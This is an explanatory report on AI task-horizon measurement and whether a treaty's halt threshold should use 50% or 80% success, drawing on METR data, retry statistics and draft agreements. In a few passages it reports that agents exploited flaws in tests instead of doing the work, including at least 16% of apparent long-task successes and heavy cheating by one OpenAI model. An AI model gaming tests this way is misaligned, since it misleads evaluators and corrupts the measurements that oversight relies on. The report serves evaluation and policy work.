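# Whether an AI halt threshold based on task length should require 50% or 80% success

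## What is a task horizon, and how could it trigger a halt to AI training?

A task horizon measures the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in human time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which researchers predict the system will succeed at a stated rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times in five, is shorter because AI systems fail more often as tasks grow longer. This definition follows *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR) updates as it tests new systems. METR tests agents, which are language models that a surrounding program equips with tools, such as a command line, so that they can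 work through many steps.

Several groups want the United States, China and other countries to agree to stop training more capable AI before anyone builds a system that people cannot control. Such an agreement needs a rule for when to stop, which could be based on a task horizon. The agreement would set a task length, an evaluator would measure the best systems, and the parties would have to stop once any system reached that length.

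### From timed tasks to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster.

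METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempted most of the tasks. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Each agent then attempted the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure. Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at roughly human performance. METR then fits a smooth S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate on each task to the time a person needs for it. This success curve is high for short tasks and falls towards zero for long ones. The agent's horizon at any chosen success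 rate is the task length at which the curve crosses that rate.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of ten-minute tasks and 15% of ten-hour tasks. METR's curve treats task length in ratios, so going from ten minutes to twenty counts as the same step as going from five hours to ten. Such a curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 77 minutes, because going from ten minutes to 77 is about the same step as going from 77 minutes to ten hours. It crosses 80% at about 15 minutes. Either figure is a correct horizon for this agent, depending on which success rate is used. Kwa and colleagues likewise found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

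### What the number does not mean

METR says the two hours in "a two-hour horizon" are the time a human needs for the task, not the time an agent can work alone. An agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, partly because it often writes code in one go and has less to look up. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon, because that is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

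An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of somebody's job. The scale is based on the times of people who had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than the maintainers did. The test tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on the messier ones. Horizons differ between fields too. According to a later METR note by one of the paper's main authors, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The same note describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

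Both mistakes would matter in negotiations. A diplomat who thinks "two months" means how long an AI can act unsupervised, or the point at which it replaces an employee, has a different danger in mind from the one the number measures.

### Halting too late and halting too early

A halt threshold is a measured value at which the parties to an agreement must stop specified AI training. It can trigger a halt too early or too late.

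A halt is late if a model with the dangerous ability already exists when the halt begins. A threshold based on task horizons is prone to this because nobody can measure a model's horizon before training it. Testing and publication add further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model, publishes a figure only once the model is public, and warns readers not to treat its table as a complete record of the most capable models. A company could therefore use a stronger model internally for months while the published figures stayed below the threshold. An agreement could shorten this delay by explicitly requiring tests during training.

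A halt is early if the parties stop while further progress would still have been safe, so they give up benefits needlessly. Most proposals plan for an end to the restrictions because of this loss, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points to a less obvious drawback, using a model of a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, until its burden outweighs the benefits of cooperation. In Gan's worked example, a voluntary agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, though this figure rests on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration and is not a forecast. If pauses become harder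 to sustain in this way, the parties to an early halt use up months of restraint that they may need later.

Stopping too late and stopping too early need not be equally bad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) plainly regard stopping too late as worse. They expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. Nobody knows how much training would produce such AI, so they set their limits low. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also argues for stopping soon because nobody knows how much training is too much. Someone who puts the risk lower, or doubts that a pause can last, will give more weight to the drawbacks of stopping early.

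An agent reaches any given task length at 50% success before it reaches that length at 80%, so a 50% threshold halts training sooner than an 80% threshold set at the same length. This lowers the risk of halting too late but raises the risk of halting too early.

### The two-month proposal

Few concrete proposals tie a halt to a task horizon. The clearest is an annex to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post criticizes a policy that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote for itself.

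That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical must have adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. One risk the framework tracks is AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. A model reaches Critical for this risk if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That faster pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI then halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

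The post first objects that this comes too late, because an agent that outdoes the best human researchers is already the danger. It also estimates that if "several months" of fivefold speed-up means six, AI will have advanced by about three years' worth at the 2024 pace before the rule applies. Five times six months is actually two and a half years, and the post assumes that progress jumps straight to five times its old speed and accelerates no further. According to the post, Anthropic, a rival developer, used a twofold speed-up for its own threshold.

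The second complaint is that OpenAI judges itself. The safety report for its GPT-5.5 model describes outside testing for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The framework assigns oversight to an internal group of OpenAI leaders. It also lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards, although OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

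The most relevant complaint for task horizons is that nobody can measure the trigger. OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast training methods become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the best-measured trend, yet the ends of the interval differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be hard to tell from noise.

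The post instead proposes halting development when an independent body determines that METR's 50% horizon has passed two months. It chooses two months because a good human researcher working without AI might need about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept, so an agent at that level could do a meaningful unit of AI research. The post concedes that this length is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps even too permissive, but puts more weight on having a concrete commitment in advance. It gives no reason for using 50%, which is the success rate in METR's headline figure.

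One commenter wanted to stop immediately. They argued that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder, and that companies and countries that promise to pause later might not follow through. The answer was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but a future red line is politically easier to accept. Another commenter asked whether the US standards agency NIST would have taken on the independent testing under a different president.

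The proposal improves on the rule it criticises more in independence than in measurability. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At the 167 working hours per month that Kwa and colleagues use, two months is 334 hours, about 21 times that limit. The uncertainty can be large even well below 16 hours. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the METR note gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. That is a factor of eleven, wider than the factor of three that the post criticises OpenAI for. The note also warns that a horizon of months has no settled meaning yet, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually work with others on projects that take months.

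A treaty would also have to specify whether "two months" means working time or time counted around the clock. The doubling time forecast in the post is about three and a half months. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would reach two months of working time (334 hours) in about 15 months, and two months counted around the clock in about 23. The comparison with a researcher's paper suggests that working time is meant.

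Events at OpenAI have since shown that a company's response to crossing its own threshold can be much weaker than a halt. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, and that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. On self-improvement, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its systems, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That sounds like a horizon of days, but without a success rate it can't be compared with the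 two-month threshold.

### Agreements that use another trigger

Most draft agreements avoid the problem by limiting the computing power used in training. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, from November 2025, counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. Some existing models exceed the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that much computation to train. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is an earlier draft that takes the same approach, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the technical mechanisms for enforcing such a limit. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which reviews the proposals made since 2023, also recommends a compute threshold,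 but one that triggers strict oversight instead of a ban.

A compute limit needs no success rate, and inspectors can apply it before training starts by tracking the chips. But better algorithms and data get more ability out of the same compute every year, so a fixed cap does not by itself stop progress, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* acknowledges. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well. Measuring task horizons would detect these gains whatever their source, but only after they had occurred.

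Other proposals describe the dangerous ability in words. Under the treaty in Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, countries would halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to loss of control. In Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause in 2035, once AI reaches the level of top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is not a prediction. OpenAI now also wants shared thresholds across the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from December, the company would judge them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but has not specified the exact level.

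None of these triggers is a task horizon, at 50% or any other success rate. Drafters who want to adopt one have the two-month post as a model, and could easily copy its length but drop the "p50" as a technicality. The text would then be incomplete, because its parties would not have agreed when to stop. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and horizons double every three and a half months, models would reach a two-month horizon at 80% seven to nine months after reaching it at 50%.

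## How much shorter is the horizon at 80% success than at 50%?

For the models that METR measured between late 2025 and spring 2026, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, and typically about six times shorter. At the recent pace of progress, a sixfold gap means that models reach a given task length at 80% success about eleven months after they reach it at 50%. The gap depends on how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

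### From the slope to the ratio

METR's curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon h and the slope b. For a task that takes a skilled person a time t, the formula that Kwa and colleagues fit to an agent's results is equivalent to:

predicted success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the predicted success rate is 50% whatever the slope b. The rate drops as tasks get longer than h, and it drops faster when b is larger.

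To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8. Then 1 + (t/h)^b must equal 1.25, so (t/h)^b is one quarter, and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/b)

The 4 comes from the odds, since an 80% success rate means four successes for every failure. The 50% horizon is therefore 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon, whatever the value of h. An agent with a two-minute horizon and one with a twenty-hour horizon have the same ratio if their curves are equally steep. At 90% there are nine successes for every failure, so the 90% horizon is h × 9^(−1/b).

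The table applies the formula to three agents that all have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Slope b | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate on a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 hours | 9% |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 hours | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 hour | 20% |

The agent in the earlier example has a slope of about 0.85, so its horizon falls from 77 minutes at 50% success to 15 minutes at 80%.

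The agent with the shallower slope, 0.6, is less dependable than the agent with a slope of 1 on a task of an hour or two, but it is more than twice as likely to finish a 100-hour task. The 80% horizon reflects only the difference on the shorter task.

### Ord's half-life model

METR's formula describes how success falls with task length but not why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. If so, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at one length has a 25% chance at twice that length.

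This model has no slope to adjust, so it predicts the same ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for every agent. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks of some length, its chance on a task three times as long is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 50% horizon is therefore slightly more than three times the 80% horizon, by a factor of ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1.

Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Dividing by 3.1 gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR had measured 15. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error. He also argued that his curve fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and was the more natural starting point because it has one adjustable number instead of two.

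The people who attempted METR's tasks didn't follow the half-life pattern. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would leave about 6% succeeding at twelve hours, but more than 20% did. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. But a group of people with different abilities would also produce a flatter curve, even if each person's risk were constant, because the weaker ones fail first. The curve for agents could flatten for a similar reason, since tasks of equal length can differ a lot in difficulty for an agent.

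Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard model of time to failure, which adds a number K for how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if K is 1, as in Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on if K is below 1. Hamilton found K significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.4 for people. On a Weibull curve, the 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/K) times the 80% horizon, so a K of 0.6 gives a factor of 6.6. That is more than twice the half-life prediction and close to what METR's curve gives for recent models.

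METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to show which is right. The choice of curve makes little difference at 80% but a large one at very high success rates. The 99% horizon, for example, is about twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's. Negotiators could therefore adopt an 80% threshold without deciding which curve is right, but not a 99% threshold.

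### The published horizons

During 2025 the gap seemed to widen with each leading model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 3.9 times as long as its 80% horizon. The ratio was 4.6 for o3 (92 and 20 minutes) and 5.5 for GPT-5 (137 and 25 minutes), according to METR figures that tdo (2025) relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached a ratio of almost 11, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks", since its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

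Much of that widening disappeared when METR changed its measurements. In January 2026 it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. After both changes, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was almost unchanged at 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon had risen from 27 to 49 minutes, so the ratio between them fell from almost eleven to six.

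On 6 October 2026, Metavert's online reference page *METR Benchmarking* copied the values below from the data file behind METR's interactive chart of its current figures. Each ratio is one horizon divided by the other.

| Model and release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4 h) | 49 min (21 to 105 min) | 6.0 |
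| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6 h) | 66 min (32 to 132 min) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6 h) | 70 min (27 to 170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 h (3.9 to 11.6 h) | 90 min (52 to 159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 h (3.1 to 12.8 h) | 54 min (24 to 109 min) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 h (8.5 to 55.1 h) | 3.1 h (1.6 to 6.7 h) | 5.6 |

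Five of the six ratios lie between 4.3 and 6.3. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is the least certain number in the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made the limit of its ability hard to determine. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". If the true 50% horizon were six or seven hours, in line with other models of the time, and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio would be between five and six. The often-quoted upper figure of ten therefore rests on one model, and a factor of about six is a better guide.

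For an agreement that applies to every developer, the relevant comparison is between the longest 50% horizon and the longest 80% horizon, which can belong to different models. Metavert cites a METR risk report that put the public frontier in mid-March 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, a factor of eight. The 12-hour figure matches Claude Opus 4.6 and the 1.5-hour figure Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview then took the lead at both levels, and the ratio fell to 5.6.

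Cheating may make the ratios look larger than they are. According to the same risk report, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. If other such successes remain in the data and are rarer on short tasks, they raise the measured success rate on long tasks and flatten the curve, which increases the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon.

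The table also leaves out the strongest recent models. METR had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated the list. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software, and the horizon estimate depended heavily on how it scored the runs with cheating.

METR published another revision of its tests on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The previous enlargement of the suite helped to cut Claude Opus 4.5's ratio nearly in half, so anyone drafting a threshold for the new suite should recalculate the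 ratio from the new results.

### Whether the ratio is stable over time

If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same speed, the ratio between them stays constant. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80% for models released from 2019 to early 2025. The three-day difference is well within the margin of error and would change the ratio by only about a tenth over six years. METR still describes the two trends as very similar. Progress has therefore mostly moved the whole success curve towards longer tasks without making it steeper or flatter. Equivalently, in the half-life model, halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon at every success rate.

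Individual models vary widely around this average. In order of release, the ratios in the table are 6.0, 5.4, 10.3, 4.3, 6.3 and 5.6, with no visible trend. Nobody yet knows how much of the variation is measurement error and how much reflects real differences between models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) raises some doubt about whether the ratio is as stable in everyday work. It estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two March figures gives a slope of about 1 and a ratio of four. The October figures give a slope of about 0.66, a ratio of about eight, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On this reading, the ratio doubled in seven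 months because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks.

A curve drawn through only two points is uncertain. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the ratio would be five. Finding the 80% horizon also means extending both curves well below two hours, the shortest task length in those figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, gives some support to the October result. It estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting the company's figures upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. With a 50% horizon of about two hours, that also implies a ratio of about eight. It would be reasonable to plan with a factor of about six on METR's tasks, but risky to assume the same factor for real research.

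### What the gap means in calendar time

A ratio of r takes log2(r) doublings to close, where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. A factor of four takes two doublings and a factor of eight takes three. Since r is 4^(1/b), the number of doublings is simply 2/b, and the delay between the two thresholds is:

delay = (2/b) × doubling time

The delay therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, even if the ratio stays the same. When horizons doubled every seven months, as in the data Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fourfold gap meant a delay of 14 months. Metavert reports that METR currently estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, or about 4.2 months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At that pace, a fourfold gap means a delay of eight and a half months, and a tenfold gap about 14 months.

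For example, the two-month threshold proposed on LessWrong is about 334 working hours. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The 50% horizon must double about 4.3 times to reach 334 hours, and the 80% horizon about 6.8 times. The table gives the resulting dates for METR's estimate and for both ends of its interval, counting from mid-April.

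| Doubling time | Two months at 50% | Two months at 80% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 days | about July 2027 | about March 2028 | 8.5 months |
| 129 days | about October 2027 | about September 2028 | 10.5 months |
| 158 days | about February 2028 | about March 2029 | 13 months |

The fastest row is close to the doubling time that the LessWrong post itself expects.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume horizons keep growing at a steady rate and the ratio stays at 5.6. They also start from a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its old suite unreliable.

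The delay is less sensitive to some of these problems than the dates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 129 days, that would shift the date of a 50% threshold by about five months. But if the error changes all human times by the same factor, it shifts the date of an 80% threshold equally, so the delay doesn't change. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the delay by about a month at most.

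The ratio is a larger source of error. At 129 days per doubling, the delay would be about nine months with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio and more than fourteen months with Claude Opus 4.6's.

Drafters can also offset a change in the success rate by changing the task length. At Mythos Preview's ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, a threshold of two working months at 50% would take effect at about the same time as one of 60 hours at 80%. Keeping the two months and raising the rate to 80% would be like setting a 50% threshold of about eleven working months. These equivalences are approximate because they depend on the slope of whichever model reaches the threshold first. A model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's slope would reach 60 hours at 80% when its 50% horizon was about 260 hours, somewhat short of two months. A model with Claude Opus 4.6's slope would reach it only when its 50% horizon was above 600 hours, nearly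 twice the limit the parties intended.

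## Does 50% success mean half of the tasks or half of the attempts?

The figure combines both. METR averages over many tasks and several attempts at each, so an agent can reach 50% by solving half of the tasks every time or by solving every task half of the time. The success curve is the same in both cases, but retrying helps only the agent that solves every task half of the time.

### Three agents with the same average

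Suppose three agents each succeed in half of their attempts at two-hour tasks, so each has a 50% horizon of two hours. The first has a 50% chance of solving each task. The second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. The third always solves one third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest. The table shows what happens when each agent attempts every task five times.

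| Agent | Success rate of one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in five | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Always solves half, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Split in thirds | 50% | 66% | 34% |

If each agent gets five attempts at a task, the first fails all five only once in 32 cases. The second gains nothing from the extra attempts, and the third gains only on the tasks where it has a 50% chance of success.

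The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is the any-of-k success, which the technical literature calls pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is the all-of-k success, or pass^k. The three agents differ in the correlation between attempts, meaning how well the result of one attempt predicts the result of the next. Any correlation arises because the attempts share a task, not because one attempt influences another. After one failure, the first agent still has a 50% chance of succeeding on its second attempt, and the second agent has no chance. The third agent has a one in six chance, because the failure makes it likely that the task is one it never solves.

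### Real agents are closest to the third

METR says the answer is "somewhere in between" half of the tasks and half of the attempts, and its example, GPT-5, behaves almost exactly like the third agent. On tasks near its 50% horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every run of the task or failed every one. If runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, METR's type of curve would predict about 60%. The prediction is that high because many tasks are so short (ten seconds, for example)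 or so long for an agent that nearly every run has the same result. At the horizon, where each run has an even chance of success, six independent runs would all agree only about 3% of the time.

Part of the explanation is that two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so Nguyen and Fithian estimate a separate difficulty for each task. They found that they also had to account for the remaining correlation between an agent's runs on the same task, since an agent can be unusually good or bad at a particular problem. The success curve can still give the correct average success rate at a given length, even if the runs behind it are far from independent.

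A task that one model never solves can still be easy for its successor. Barry, a statistician writing for METR in March 2026, listed the six public tasks in the suite that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve every time. Opus 4.5 failed every run of three of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months later, succeeded in all its runs of one of those three, 83% of its runs of another, and none of its runs of the third.

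When an agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others, small chance differences early in the run seem to decide the outcome. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software bugs. Two runs on the same bug usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small difference grew into a different strategy. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero did not make the results repeatable.

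### How far retries extend the horizon

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with chance p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten attempts, that chance is 50% when p is only 6.7%. On METR's curve, the success rate falls to 6.7% at about 27 times the 50% horizon if the slope b is 0.8, 14 times if it is 1, and about 80 times if it is 0.6. With a slope of 0.8, an agent with a two-hour horizon could thus solve half of all 54-hour tasks by trying each one ten times. If attempts are perfectly correlated, the horizon stays at two hours no matter how many the agent makes.

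The published results from repeated attempts are much closer to the correlated end. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that required finding and repairing planted security flaws in real software. The table shows three of these agents and two from the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, for which k is five. The last column shows what any-of-k success would be if the agent had the same chance of success on every task.

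| Agent | One attempt | All of k | Any of k | Any of k if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (k = 4) | 67.1% | 52.8% | 79.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra (k = 4) | 64.2% | 55.2% | 72.8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (k = 4) | 57.6% | 36.8% | 73.6% | 97% |
| Devstral-2 (k = 5) | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% | 99% |
| DeepSWE-preview (k = 5) | 34.4% | 15.5% | 52.9% | 88% |

Retrying helped every agent, but far less than it would have if the attempts were independent. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of the 250 security tasks on every attempt and never solved 68. On the other 44, it passed about half of its attempts, much like the third agent in the example.

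These gains can be translated roughly into task length. On a success curve with a slope of 0.8, DeepSeek's rise from 57.6% to 73.6% equals the gain from making the tasks about 2.5 times shorter. For the five agents in the table, the equivalent factor ranges from 1.7 to 2.6. If attempts were independent, four would multiply the 50% horizon by 8, and five would multiply it by 11. The comparison is loose because neither test sorts its tasks by human time, but it suggests that a handful of retries multiplies the horizon by two or slightly more.

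Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as failed if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocks it. If a filter blocked the same task four times, the task would look like one the model can never solve.

The correlation also varies between agents and fields. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model had mixed results on 19 tasks and solved no task on all eight attempts. An Opus model solved six tasks every time, failed eight every time and had mixed results on 11. Mixed results are more likely with eight attempts than with four, so these counts are not directly comparable with those from four attempts. Still, the Gemini model is closer than GPT-6 Astra to the agent with an even chance on every task.

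Switching to a different model can help more than retrying the same one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of the security tasks at least once in four attempts. Adding four attempts from each of the next two models in the ranking raised the total to 226.

A few attempts can't show whether an agent would succeed at least once in hundreds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a task with no success in the observed runs may still have a success rate above zero. If an agent has a 2% chance of success per attempt, all eight runs in a test will fail about 85% of the time, and the evaluator will probably record that the agent never solves the task. Someone who makes a hundred independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. This matters most when attackers can retry cheaply and unnoticed.

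### Requiring success every time

All-of-k success instead measures how far a user can depend on the agent, and it can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on single attempts and gains more from retries, but GPT-6 Astra solves more tasks four times out of four. Researchers at Princeton also found a substantial gap between any-of-k and all-of-k success in every model they tested.

In *The reliability gap* (2026), Merlet Echavarría applied the stricter standard to METR's data by looking for the task length at which there is a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), this horizon was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, at which a single run succeeds half of the time, by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original suite and 2.39 on the enlarged one, averaged over models.

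Those factors are small. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an agent would need a single-attempt success rate of 84% to have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row, and at a slope of 0.8 the horizon would shrink eightfold. If repeated attempts at a task always had the same result, the horizon wouldn't shrink at all. A factor of 2.33 means that an agent has an even chance of four straight successes when its single-attempt rate is about 66%. The security results agree well with this, although they come from different tasks and newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts and solved 53% of tasks four times out of four.

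The factor also shows that "50% reliability" understates how dependable an agent is on the tasks it can do. At the doubling time of 129 days used earlier, models would reach a threshold that requires four successes out of four, half of the time, about five months after passing the ordinary 50% threshold. They would take about eleven months to reach an 80% threshold, even though it sounds less demanding.

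### What agreement between runs can reveal

Repeated runs may also help explain why agents fail on long tasks. After Hamilton fitted his more flexible curve, Ord concluded that an agent's risk of a fatal mistake falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow from the curve, because a mixture of risky and safe tasks flattens the combined curve even if the risk is constant within each task, just as a mixture of weaker and stronger people does. Zhao proves that such differences between tasks can produce any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less. A risk that rises during each task can also produce these curves.

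Under certain assumptions, running each task twice distinguishes these cases. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass a similar two-hour task once, because both require 120 minutes of work at the same risk. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than a repeat of the first hour, so the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours. If the risk falls, that task is longer than two hours.

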